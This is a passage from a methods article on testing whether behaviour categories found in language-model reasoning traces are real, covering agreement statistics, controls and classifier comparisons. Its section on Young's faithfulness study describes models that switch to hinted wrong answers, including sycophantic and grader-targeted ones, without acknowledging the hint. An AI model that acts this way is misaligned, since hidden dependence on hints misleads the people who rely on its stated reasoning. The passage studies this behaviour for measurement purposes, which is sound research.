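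But leakage probably explains little of the main result. The three-class classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.82 to 0.83 on held-out steps from its training data, and 0.76 to 0.88 on other combinations of models and datasets, which included entirely different problems. It scored 0.69 to 0.81 on three more models. What BERT learned therefore carries over to new traces, though the labels used to score it still came from GPT-4o-mini.

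### Controls

Both papers report the same test with shuffled labels. For verification, exploration and self-talk, Belkhiter and colleagues kept the number of positive labels but assigned them to steps at random, then trained new BERT classifiers on them. The training loss hardly fell, and for the category itself, precision (the share of flagged steps that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's steps that the classifier finds) were both between 0.00 and 0.06. With the real labels, macro-averaged precision and recall were between 0.76 and 0.90.

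These ranges exaggerate the difference, because the macro average also includes performance on steps outside the category. A classifier that always answers "no" has a recall of 0 for the category and 1 for everything else, which averages to 0.5. The range of 0.76 to 0.90 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.5. The gap is still clear, and it shows that BERT can learn GPT-4o-mini's labels from the text.

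Passing this test does not show that the categories are right. Suppose someone labelled every step containing an equals sign as "verification". BERT would learn the rule easily and fail on a shuffled version, so this absurd category would pass too. Because shuffling breaks every link between text and label, the test rules out only labels unrelated to the text. Belkhiter and colleagues also wanted it to show that GPT-4o-mini's annotation gives robust access to the true labels, which shuffling cannot establish. They acknowledge in *TRACES* that they did no human annotation study, and call for one.

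A random group of the same size as a category is a more useful control when the second classifier is given only definitions than when it is trained on labels, where it is equivalent to shuffling the labels. In a definitions-only test, a language model would describe the random group as if it were a category, and the second classifier would use that description to look for the group's members. The classifier should identify the members of a real category much more accurately.

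Random groups are still a weak control. A stricter one starts with a random sentence and adds its nearest neighbours in activation space until the group is as large as the category. This group is compact, but its position is arbitrary. If the second classifier recognises such groups as accurately as it recognises the real categories, its accuracy comes from closeness in activation space, and the source method's particular boundaries do not improve it.

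Another control is a classifier given only the length of a step and its position in the trace. This matters for the 13 categories because they partly follow the order of a solution, with restatements of the problem near the start and conclusions near the end. On average, the reasoning models first reached the correct answer within a third of their steps, and verification and conclusions were much more common after that point. Position alone might therefore separate constructive from evaluative steps quite well. A category that tends to come late can still be meaningful, but if the text adds little to what position already predicts, the label mostly reflects the stage of the solution. Neither paper reports this control. Paraphrase tests would still be needed to check whether the classifier relies on telltale words.

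Researchers also need to know how high a score they can reasonably expect. GPT-4o-mini labelled the 1,000 steps five times, and the runs agreed with a kappa of 0.780 (in a version for more than two sets of labels). A second classifier is unlikely to agree with a judge much more than the judge agrees with itself, so GPT-4o's 0.601 looks better against 0.780 than against 1. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because taking the most consistent label removes much of that variation. More likely, the two models draw the boundaries between some categories in different places.

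The ceiling also depends on the temperature setting. These runs used a temperature of 1.0, which lets a model vary its answers. At a temperature near zero, the judge would give almost the same answers every time, and the ceiling would be close to 1 however vague the categories were. Agreement between people does not depend on temperature. People and LLM judges agreed only moderately about single sentences in Venhoff and colleagues' categories, so even a good classifier may not reach much higher agreement when categories are vague.

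### A factorial plan

A study that compares a linear probe on activations with an LLM judge reading text can't tell whether a difference comes from the classifier or from its input. A factorial experiment avoids this by combining every option for one factor with every option for the others. The smallest useful version has eight runs:

| Classifier and input | One label per sentence | Yes or no for each category |
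|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, sentence alone | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Text encoder, sentence plus the five before it | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| LLM judge, sentence alone | Run 5 | Run 6 |
| LLM judge, sentence plus the five before it | Run 7 | Run 8 |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the output, runs 1 and 3 only in the input, and runs 1 and 5 only in the classifier. Each factor has four such comparisons, which also show whether its effect depends on the other two. For example, context might improve the judge's classifications but worsen the encoder's. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting run would not reveal this.

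Neither classifier can take activations as input, so two further runs would train the same type of linear classifier, one on activations and the other on text embeddings. Only the input would differ between these runs, but the classifier's capacity to memorise would need a separate check.

Comparing the encoder with the judge still confounds the effect of the classifier with that of the design, because the encoder needs labelled sentences while the judge can work from definitions. Fine-tuning an open language model on the encoder's training labels would separate the two effects, though it would take some extra work.

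All runs should use the same held-out traces, with the controls alongside. Researchers should also write down beforehand what counts as a pass. Reasonable criteria might be:

- Recognition: the category's F1 is at least 0.1 above the best control, including the one based on length and position.
- Agreement: chance-corrected agreement reaches at least 80% of the source method's agreement with its own reruns.
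- Stable finding: the original result keeps its direction in all eight runs and at least half its size in six.

These numbers are only illustrations. Tibshirani and Walther's 0.8 to 0.9 comes from simulated clusters that were well separated, and sentences in a reasoning trace often aren't. A pilot on separate traces could supply better thresholds, but researchers have to fix them before the main test because some results may pass by luck. Fifteen categories and eight runs give 120 results, and if each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about six would.

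Researchers also need a rule for categories that fail. If the classifiers confuse "checking" with "uncertainty", for example, a category that merges the two would almost certainly pass, because merging removes the boundary that caused the disagreement. The merged category should therefore count as new and have its own test on new traces.

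## How agreement between two labellings is measured

Whether a category passes a reclassification test can depend on the measure of agreement. Suppose a source method and a second classifier label the same 1,000 sentences. The table's rows are the source method's labels, and its columns are the second classifier's.

| | Computing | Checking | Planning | Source total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 540 | 40 | 20 | 600 |
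| Checking | 60 | 170 | 20 | 250 |
| Planning | 30 | 30 | 90 | 150 |
| Second classifier's total | 630 | 240 | 130 | 1,000 |

The diagonal holds the sentences that got the same label both times. Common measures of agreement give values from 0.35 to 0.80 for this table.

### Raw agreement, kappa and F1

Raw agreement is the share of sentences on the diagonal:

p_o = (540 + 170 + 90) / 1,000 = 0.80

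Common categories inflate this figure: a classifier that labelled every sentence "computing" would score 0.60.

To find the chance agreement that Cohen's kappa subtracts, multiply the two labellers' shares for each category and add the results:

p_e = 0.60 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.15 × 0.13 = 0.4575

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.3425 / 0.5425 = 0.63

The classifier that always answers "computing" gets a kappa of exactly 0.

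Neither number shows which categories are causing trouble. Recall does: it is 540/600 = 0.90 for computing, 170/250 = 0.68 for checking and 90/150 = 0.60 for planning. But a classifier can raise its recall for a category just by using the label more often. F1 also takes these false alarms into account:

F1 = 2 × (sentences with the label in both) / (source total + second classifier's total)

For checking, F1 is 340/490, or 0.69. Computing gets 0.88 and planning 0.64, so macro-F1, the average of the three, is 0.74. Planning counts as much as computing in this average, although computing has four times as many sentences. F1 is not corrected for chance, so the 0.74 should be compared with the macro-F1 of about 0.33 that random labels with the same totals would give.

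### When one label dominates

Suppose the labellers disagree on the same 200 sentences, but 780 of the 800 agreed sentences are labelled computing, with ten each for checking and planning. Raw agreement is still 0.80. Chance agreement rises to 0.74 because two labellers who both choose "computing" most of the time will often match by chance. Kappa therefore falls to 0.23.

Statisticians call it a paradox when two raters agree on most cases but kappa is low. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an extreme case in which the raters agree on 90 of 100 cases and kappa is −0.05. All 90 agreements are on the common label. Each rater used the rare label five times, never for the same case. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead, which is 0.895 for the same table. But if the study were about the behaviour with the rare label, such as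 "checking", kappa would be a much better guide.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs ruled out breeding. The vets agreed on 53 eyes, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the two answers were about equally common among the agreed cases, kappa rose to 0.77, with the same seven disagreements. They suggest reporting agreement separately for each answer, which in the original data was 94% for "fit for breeding" and 22% for "unfit". Their formula is the same as F1, so a study that lists F1 for every category already does this.

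*Measuring agreement among several raters* similarly recommends examining kappa for each category separately. Treating each category in the 1,000-sentence table as a yes-or-no question gives a kappa of 0.68 for computing and 0.59 each for checking and planning.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, so kappas from datasets with different mixes of behaviour aren't directly comparable. A classifier could get a lower kappa on easy problems than on hard ones just because easy problems need less checking, which makes the checking label rarer.

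### Movement behind a stable total

The source method labels 250 sentences as checking and the second classifier labels 240, so the share of checking sentences falls only from 25% to 24%. But the second classifier relabels 80 of the original 250, almost a third, as computing (60) or planning (20), and it adds 70 others to the checking category. Researchers who compared only the totals would miss these changes, and a claim about what checking sentences do could rest on quite different sentences under the second classifier.

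McNemar's test checks whether such movement is lopsided. With b sentences leaving a category and c entering it,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For checking, this is 10²/150 = 0.67, well below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The other two categories exceed it. Computing loses 60 sentences and gains 90, which gives 6.0, and planning loses 60 and gains 40, which gives 4.0. The second classifier therefore seems to apply the computing label more readily than the first, while it moves sentences into and out of checking in roughly equal numbers.

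Balanced disagreement usually means that the category's border is vague or the labels are noisy. Lopsided disagreement, where most disputed cases go the same way, suggests that one classifier uses a broader definition, and researchers may be able to fix this by rewording the definition. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found an extreme example among classifiers that judged whether reasoning traces acknowledged a hint. For one type of hint, a pipeline of text patterns and language models labelled 883 traces as acknowledging the hint when Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Young attributes this to different definitions, because the pipeline counted a mention of the hint, whereas Claude checked for signs that the answer depended on it.

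McNemar's test doesn't measure agreement. If the second classifier rejected all 250 sentences that the first had labelled as checking and chose 250 others, the result would be 0. A small imbalance can also be significant in a large sample. For another type of hint, Young counted 313 disagreements in one direction and 230 in the other, which gives a χ² of 12.7, although the two classifiers' overall rates differed by only 2.9 percentage points.

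### When the categories have different names

If the second method derives its own categories, the columns might be called "cluster 1", "cluster 2" and "cluster 3". Researchers must then match each cluster to a source category before they can calculate kappa or F1. The Hungarian algorithm, which Venhoff and colleagues used to pair SAE directions, can also find the pairing that puts the most sentences on the diagonal. In the example, the best of the six possible pairings matches 800 sentences and the next best 590. With 15 categories there are over a trillion pairings, but the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

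Choosing the pairing with the highest agreement favours coincidental matches, so even two unrelated groupings tend to score above chance. Choosing the pairing on one set of traces and calculating the agreement on another avoids this bias.

The adjusted Rand index avoids matching categories by counting pairs of sentences, as prediction strength does. Let A be the number of pairs that the source method puts together, B the number that the second classifier puts together, T the number that both put together, and M the number of all pairs. Then

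ARI = (T − AB/M) / (½(A + B) − AB/M)

In the example, A is 222,000, B is 235,200, T is 167,700 and M is 499,500. The number of shared pairs expected by chance, AB/M, is about 104,533, so

ARI = (167,700 − 104,533) / (228,600 − 104,533) = 0.51

As *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* (2018) mentions, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is the same as Cohen's kappa calculated on pairs of items. The two labellings agree on whether to join or separate 75.6% of pairs, compared with 50.3% by chance, which gives an ARI of 0.51. Kappa calculated on individual items is 0.63 for the same labels, so a threshold for one measure shouldn't be used for the other.

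The number of pairs in a category grows with the square of its size, so large categories dominate the ARI. The computing category has 60% of the source method's sentences but 81% of its same-category pairs. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) illustrates the effect with two groupings of 56 objects, each with two categories of 20 and two of eight. If the groupings agree perfectly on the large categories but are unrelated on the small ones, the ARI is 0.90. In the reverse case, it is 0.36.

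Warrens and van der Hoef also show that the ARI is a weighted average of scores for single categories. When the source categories are compared with the second classifier's labels, their formula gives 0.65 for computing, 0.10 for checking and −0.07 for planning. The planning score is negative even though 60% of planning sentences keep their label, because the formula only measures whether planning sentences stay together. The second classifier puts 43.6% of planning pairs in the same category, compared with 47.1% of all pairs, many of them in computing. Where the two classifiers share category names, F1 or a kappa for each category is a better guide to small categories.

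Mutual information gives small categories more influence. It measures how much one label tells you about the other:

I = Σ p_ij log [ p_ij / (p_i p_j) ]

Here p_ij is the share of sentences in one cell of the table, and p_i and p_j are the shares in its row and column. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is usually I divided by the average entropy of the two labellings. Entropy measures how evenly the sentences are spread over the categories. The example has an NMI of 0.35.

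*Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (Gates, 2025) reports that pair counting favours broad overlap between large groups, while mutual information is more sensitive to sharp matches between small ones. The 90 sentences that both classifiers call planning supply only 2% of the pairs in T, but they add 0.14 to the mutual information, compared with 0.19 from the 540 sentences that both call computing. Unlike the ARI, NMI is not corrected for chance, though an adjusted version is.

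### When one category becomes two

Suppose instead that the two methods differ only in that the second divides the 250 checking sentences into 150 that recalculate something and 100 that reread the question. One-to-one pairing would penalise this split, but two one-way measures, the Wallace indices, reveal it:

W = T / A = 0.93

V = T / B = 1

V is 1 because any two sentences that the second method groups together have the same source label. W is lower because the second method separates some pairs of sentences that share a source label. If the second method had only merged source categories, W would be 1 and V would be lower.

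Real data usually give less clear-cut results. Warrens and van der Hoef compared eight known classes of protein from the bacterium *E. coli* with four K-means clusters and found a W of 0.88 and a V of 0.75. Much of the difference came from one cluster that contained 68 of the 77 proteins in one class and 34 of the 35 in another.

After identifying a split, researchers can map both new categories to checking and calculate kappa. They should choose this mapping on separate traces too, and report agreement before and after it, since merging categories can raise agreement by itself. Without a limit on the number of categories, the mapping becomes meaningless, because a method that gave every sentence its own category would match any source labels perfectly.

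### Confidence intervals for sentences from the same trace

Sentences from one trace aren't independent evidence. If a model checks its work in an unusual way on one problem, a classifier may mislabel a dozen sentences in that trace for the same reason. Kowalska and colleagues describe the same problem with the two eyes of one dog, and warn that ignoring it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

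If all 1,000 sentences were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the raw agreement of 0.80 would be about 0.775 to 0.825. If they instead came from 40 traces of 25 sentences each, and agreement on one sentence had a correlation of 0.1 with agreement on another from the same trace, the variance would be 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 0.75 to 0.85.

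Researchers can estimate the interval without knowing the correlation in advance. They draw 40 traces at random with replacement, keep all the sentences in each, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this at least a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This also works for kappa, macro-F1 and ARI, but the interval will be unreliable if there are only a handful of traces. If the data contain several attempts at each problem, researchers should resample whole problems instead of individual traces.

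McNemar's test also assumes independence. If the same factor of 3.4 applied to the movements between categories, the test statistic would shrink from 6.0 to about 1.8 for computing and from 4.0 to about 1.2 for planning. Neither would be significant, and the apparent lean towards computing might come from a few unusual traces.

### Low agreement with an outside scheme

If one scheme sorted the 1,000 sentences by subject, such as algebra or geometry, and another sorted them by function (computing, checking or planning), the ARI would probably be near 0. That wouldn't count against either scheme, because they measure different properties of a sentence.

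Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, defend their categories in this way. To organise maths problems for training language models by reinforcement learning, they used K-means to sort the DeepMath collection into ten clusters. Each unit was a whole problem with its solution. The inputs were mostly SAE activations from a small language model, plus 26 simple statistics such as length and the proportion of digits.

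The clusters hardly matched the dataset's topic labels. The ARI was 0.04 and the NMI 0.09, and only 11% of the problems belonged to their cluster's most common topic. Jing and colleagues argue that topic labels describe a problem's subject, while the clusters follow patterns inside the model. A cluster can therefore mix topics but still group problems with similar difficulty, format or style of solution.

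The low ARI alone doesn't show that the two schemes are unrelated. If 200 equally common topics were divided evenly among ten equal clusters, with each topic entirely in one cluster, the ARI would be only 0.09, because most pairs of items in the same cluster would have different topics. But the NMI would be about 0.61, so the measured NMI of 0.09 does indicate that the clusters and topics have little in common.

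Jing and colleagues' reply is plausible, but the same reply could be made for any grouping, even a random one, since that would also match the topics poorly. They need to show that the clusters capture something other than topic. The cluster summaries, which a GPT-5.4-based agent wrote and the researchers reviewed, describe differences in solution length, difficulty and format. But length was one of the inputs, so some of these differences were built in. Clustering again without the 26 statistics would show how much the clusters depend on them. A second classifier could then assign new problems to clusters using only the summaries, with groups based on topic and length as controls. It might do this poorly, since two of the ten summaries are mainly about limits.

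Drawing each batch of training problems mostly from one cluster gave an average accuracy of 49.8% on six maths tests, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training. The gain came from the 2024 AIME, where the score rose by the equivalent of one problem out of 30. Without that test, batching by cluster would have done slightly worse than ordinary training. The clusters look more useful when combined with an easy-to-hard ordering, where adding the batching raised accuracy from 50.9% to 52.5%.

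However, Jing and colleagues did not try batching by topic label or by random groups of the same sizes, so the improvement might not depend on these particular clusters. A direct test of the reply would train with each kind of batch, keeping the problems and their order of difficulty as similar as possible. If the clusters capture something useful that the topics miss, batching by cluster should work better than batching by topic.

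## How the type of classifier affects the result

A weak classifier can miss a category that is really there, and a strong one can learn a category that somebody made up.

### What each type can pick up

The simplest type of classifier is a list of word patterns. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) used keyword rules to sort 250 word sequences that are common in reasoning traces into nine categories. A script tries the rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match. Backtracking comes before verification, so "Wait, let's check" counts as backtracking. Zhao and colleagues inspected the 25 sequences that fit more than one category and judged that the order always picked each one's main function, but they did not compare the rules with another classifier.

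Keyword rules always give the same answer for the same text, so it is easy to find out why they disagree with another method. But they miss a check that uses no cue words, such as "408 ÷ 24 = 17", and a rule that looks for "check" will also flag a problem about paying by check.

A linear probe works on activations instead of words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the formula for one common version, which scores a unit of n tokens as

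f = (1/n) Σ wᵀx_j

Here x_j is the activation vector for token j, and w is a list of learned weights. The probe scores each token and averages the scores, so it can only use a property that varies along a straight line in the activations. Suppose one direction tracks the model's confidence, and the model checks its work when its confidence is either very low or very high. Checking sentences then lie at both ends of the line with computing sentences in between, and no single cut-off separates them. A small neural network, which has an extra layer between its input and its output, can learn both cut-offs, but it is also flexible enough to learn arbitrary rules.

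A fine-tuned text encoder reads the words in order, so it can learn that "wait" means different things before a calculation and before a change of plan. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights, so the encoder can also learn the labeller's quirks. It can't detect a distinction that appears in the activations but not in the text.

An LLM judge has the same blind spot, but it needs no labelled examples and can recognise a check in unfamiliar wording. It is unlikely to reproduce an arbitrary boundary unless the definition describes one. However, its labels also depend on how the model already interprets "checking".

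### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers first met the problem of overly strong classifiers in linguistics, where they trained probes to find parts of speech in a model's activations. A probe can score well on this task just by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabelled the text to match, so that "walk" might be an adjective every time it occurs. They then compared the probe's scores:

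selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a linear probe gets 90% on the real task and 60% on the control, while a small neural network gets 92% and 85%. The network's selectivity is only 7 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe, so its two extra points of accuracy are weak evidence that it found more in the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech. The networks were more accurate on a harder task, finding which words depend on each other grammatically, and a redesign could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy.

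In a control task, each word keeps the same random label throughout, so a probe can memorise the labels and apply them to held-out text. The shuffled labels that Belkhiter and colleagues used do not allow this. Sentences rarely repeat word for word, so a control task for behaviour categories needs to base its labels on another feature that recurs. Researchers could assign a random category to each opening word, so that every sentence starting with "Wait" is labelled as planning and every sentence starting with "So" as checking.

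A classifier could also rely on a state's position in the reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a trace help a model recover the right answer when researchers transplant them into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. To check for this, one control gives all the states at a position the same random label.

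A stricter control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn that early states do better, so if the real probe outperforms it, the difference must come from differences between states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. This control would also suit behaviour categories, since many of them depend on position too.

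Researchers began criticising selectivity soon after Hewitt and Liang proposed it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. In a control task, "love" always has the same label, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore to memorise the labels and guess the most common one for new words. A probe that does badly at memorising and guessing won't necessarily do well on tasks where context matters.

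*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the selectivity measure seems to have been misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test of selectivity in the same paper gave the opposite result. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain the information a control task requires. But the control task requires only the identity of the word the model is reading, which activations usually encode.

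*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates probes by description length instead of accuracy. Description length is the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs more data or a more complicated rule produces a longer code, even if it is just as accurate.

High selectivity is not enough to show that activations encode a behaviour category. If the real labels mostly follow the word "Wait", a probe that detects only that word will have high selectivity, because it can't match random labels for thousands of words. Researchers still recommend selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats a high value as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

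### The probe in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues' probe is a useful example because its score is respectable and it has few controls. GPT-4o assigned the sentences in 20 traces, two for each of ten maths problems, to eight human-made categories. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence at the last layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict the labels. They used grouped five-fold cross-validation: they split the traces into five groups, keeping each trace whole, and tested the probe on each group after training it on the other four.

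The probe's macro-F1 was 0.71, but it recognised some categories better than others. It correctly labelled 79% of uncertainty-management sentences and 74% of computation sentences, but only about two-thirds of self-checking sentences. It mislabelled 10% of the self-checking sentences as consolidating results, 9% as managing uncertainty and 6% as computing.

The scores for rare categories are based on very little data. The 20 traces average 144 sentences each, for a total of about 2,900. Only 0.7% of the labelled sentences, or about 20, state the final answer, but this category counts for an eighth of the macro-F1. Some leakage is also possible, because the two traces for a problem could land in different groups even if each trace is kept whole.

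There was no control task and no baseline that used only the text. Even a linear probe needs these checks, because this model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and a linear classifier can usually fit any labels in its training data when there are more dimensions than sentences. Testing on held-out traces guards against pure memorisation, but not against a shortcut that works in every trace, such as detecting the word "Wait". Training the same logistic regression on word counts would show how much the activations add.

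The test also starts with labels based on text and looks for them in activations, whereas SAE categories start in activations and a classifier then has to recognise them in text. Finding text categories in activations is probably easier, because the model computes its activations from the text and they are likely to reflect most distinctions that a reader can see. An SAE direction, however, might track something that a reader can't see in the text, such as the probability the model assigns to its next token. So this probe's 0.71 on GPT-4o's categories doesn't show that a text encoder would reach 0.71 on SAE categories.

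### Encoders, probes and judges on the same labels

Studies that compare different types of classifier on the same labels have mostly used categories defined by people, and often text other than reasoning traces. In these studies, classifiers trained on labelled examples tend to perform similarly. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares linear probes with fine-tuned encoders on sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records. For governance, a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B was right 86.4% of the time, and the best encoder 89.7%.

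LLM judges that see no examples often do worse than simpler classifiers. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), they scored 5.6 points lower than a method that embeds each text and labels it according to its nearest labelled neighbours.

The gap between types of classifier depends on the kind of category. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most prompted language models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like encoder at classifying texts as positive or negative, but the encoder beat most of them at classifying genre and topic. Everyone has a rough idea of what a positive text is, but the genre and topic labels followed specific guidelines that the encoder could learn from examples.

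SAE categories are probably more like genres in this respect. An encoder could use examples to learn where an SAE separates Self-Checking from Expressing Uncertainty, but a judge would have to rely on Venhoff and colleagues' overlapping descriptions. An encoder may well recover SAE categories better than a judge does, but this wouldn't be evidence that the categories are good.

The performance of a judge also varies a lot with its instructions. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), people labelled sentences from reasoning traces using a theory of how humans solve maths problems, and language models then tried to reproduce the labels:

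| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.5% | 47.5% |
| With labelled examples | 60.4% | 50.4% |
| With a detailed guidebook | 67.6% | 57.7% |
| With both | 68.1% | 60.9% |

Better instructions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 8.6 points, and switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o with the fullest prompt lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Both changes are larger than the gap between judges and the nearest-neighbour method in *The Embedder's Dilemma*. A poor result from one judge with one prompt therefore isn't good evidence about LLM judges in general.

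Systems that work from the same definitions can also differ. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested one model, Jev, on labelling tasks from 24 papers. Jev had no training on the tasks and followed instructions based on each paper's own prompt or guidelines. On 17 of 46 test sets, it at least matched the original paper's prompted language model but fell short of that paper's own method.

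A fuller comparison of classifiers on reasoning sentences would be feasible. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compared LLM judges on 7,067 sentences with human-verified labels, and chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with those labels. Researchers could use the same sentences to test word patterns, probes and encoders.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) offers a good design for such a study. It compares probes with prompted language models and with fully fine-tuned ones whose output layer was replaced with a linear classifier. If all of these used the same underlying model, the probe and the fine-tuned version would differ mainly in whether training could change the layers below the classifier.

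### Three classifiers for acknowledged hints

Young's study compares classifiers on reasoning traces. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and called a trace "faithful" if the reasoning acknowledged the hint. People defined this category in advance, so the study doesn't test categories discovered inside a model.

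One classifier used only word patterns, such as "professor said". The pipeline applied the same patterns and sent any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace separately. The word patterns labelled 74.4% of the traces faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depended heavily on the type of hint:

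| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Faithful for pipeline only | Faithful for Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor's opinion) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Unethical (a stolen answer key) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Metadata (an answer in the question's tags) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
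| Grader (the answer the grading system expects) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67 (1 would mean the same order). With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90.

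*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same traces, states that the relative rankings remain stable across the two classifiers, but these reversals contradict that. It does help explain Qwen's fall. Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of Qwen's sycophancy traces, the lowest rate of any model, but 96.4% of its grader traces. If every type of hint had equal weight, Sonnet's labels would rank Qwen third instead of seventh, so its rank depends on the mix of hints as well as on the classifier.

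### How much is due to the type of classifier

According to Young, the classifiers disagree because word patterns detect mentions of the hint, while Sonnet judges whether the answer depends on it. If a model writes that a professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B, the patterns count the response as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet's prompt, which appears in the companion paper, required it to answer no when a model mentions a hint only to dismiss it, question it or verify it independently.

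This explanation fits the sycophancy traces very well. Reasoning that depends on a professor's opinion almost always mentions the professor, so a stricter definition should remove many traces from the faithful category and add almost none. The split of 883 to 2 is consistent with this. The patterns alone accepted 96.8% of these traces and the whole pipeline accepted 97.3%, so the panel had little effect, and nearly all of the disagreement is between the word patterns and Sonnet.

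But this explanation doesn't account for the 722 traces, across all hints, that the pipeline rejected and Sonnet accepted. The pipeline rejects a trace only when no pattern matches and the panel votes no, so Sonnet accepted 40% of the 1,791 traces that the panel rejected. Young reports in the companion paper that Sonnet had the same prompt template as the panel, and both are LLM judges, so neither a difference in definition nor the type of classifier can explain these disagreements.

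The panel and Sonnet also read different amounts of text. Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters for the panel, but gave Sonnet up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and end. The median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across the 12 models, or very roughly 3,000 to 15,000 characters. The panel must often have missed much of the reasoning, perhaps including the point where the model settled on the hinted answer.

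The pipeline also applies two standards. A trace that matches a pattern passes if it mentions the hint, but a trace without a match passes only if the panel judges that the answer depends on the hint. A model that writes "the professor suggested" is therefore held to a lower standard than one that makes the same point in other words.

An inconsistency in the figures makes it harder to tell how much the panel contributed. The word-pattern rates for the 12 models average to about 74.4%, as they should, but the rates for the five hint types average to 81.9% when weighted by the number of traces. The panel added about 70 traces to the pipeline's faithful total if 81.9% is right, but about 840 if 74.4% is right. The conclusion that the panel hardly affected the sycophancy split relies on the figures by hint type.

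Young also observes that word patterns and Sonnet agree more closely with each other than either does with the pipeline, because their overall rates are only 4.7 points apart. But the patterns were 43 points above Sonnet on sycophancy hints and 10 points below it on metadata hints, and these differences partly cancel out in the overall rates.

The choice of classifier clearly affects the result, but the effect of its type remains unknown because the word patterns differ from Sonnet in both type and definition. Asking Sonnet only whether the reasoning mentions the hint would separate these two effects. If its answers then matched the patterns, the definition would explain the sycophancy gap. Sending the panel every trace, with the same 8,000 characters that Sonnet received, would show how much LLM judges differ when given the same question and text. Neither run has to be expensive, since Sonnet's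 original judgments cost $48.99. Finding out which classifier is more accurate would take human labels, which the study doesn't have.

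## How the classifier's input affects the result

The sentence "So it's 408" counts as computing if it follows "17 × 20 is 340, and 17 × 4 is 68", but as checking if it follows "Let me redo 17 × 24 another way to be sure". Even a good classifier can't distinguish the two cases if it receives only the short sentence. Young's classifiers also differed in how much of each trace they read. Researchers also choose whether a classifier reads text or activations and, for activations, which layers and tokens it reads.

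### Context before and after a sentence

The annotation guide in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* tells labellers to consider context, because a sentence can contain a keyword for one category but belong to another. It also has a separate set of labels for paragraphs (general, explore and verify). A labeller can therefore mark a sentence as planning and its paragraph as verifying, but a classifier that reads single sentences misses the paragraph label.

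Context can also spread labelling errors from one sentence to the next. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* includes the previous sentences and their labels in the labelling prompt. If the classifier wrongly labels the first sentence of a passage as verification, it may well give the rest the same label.

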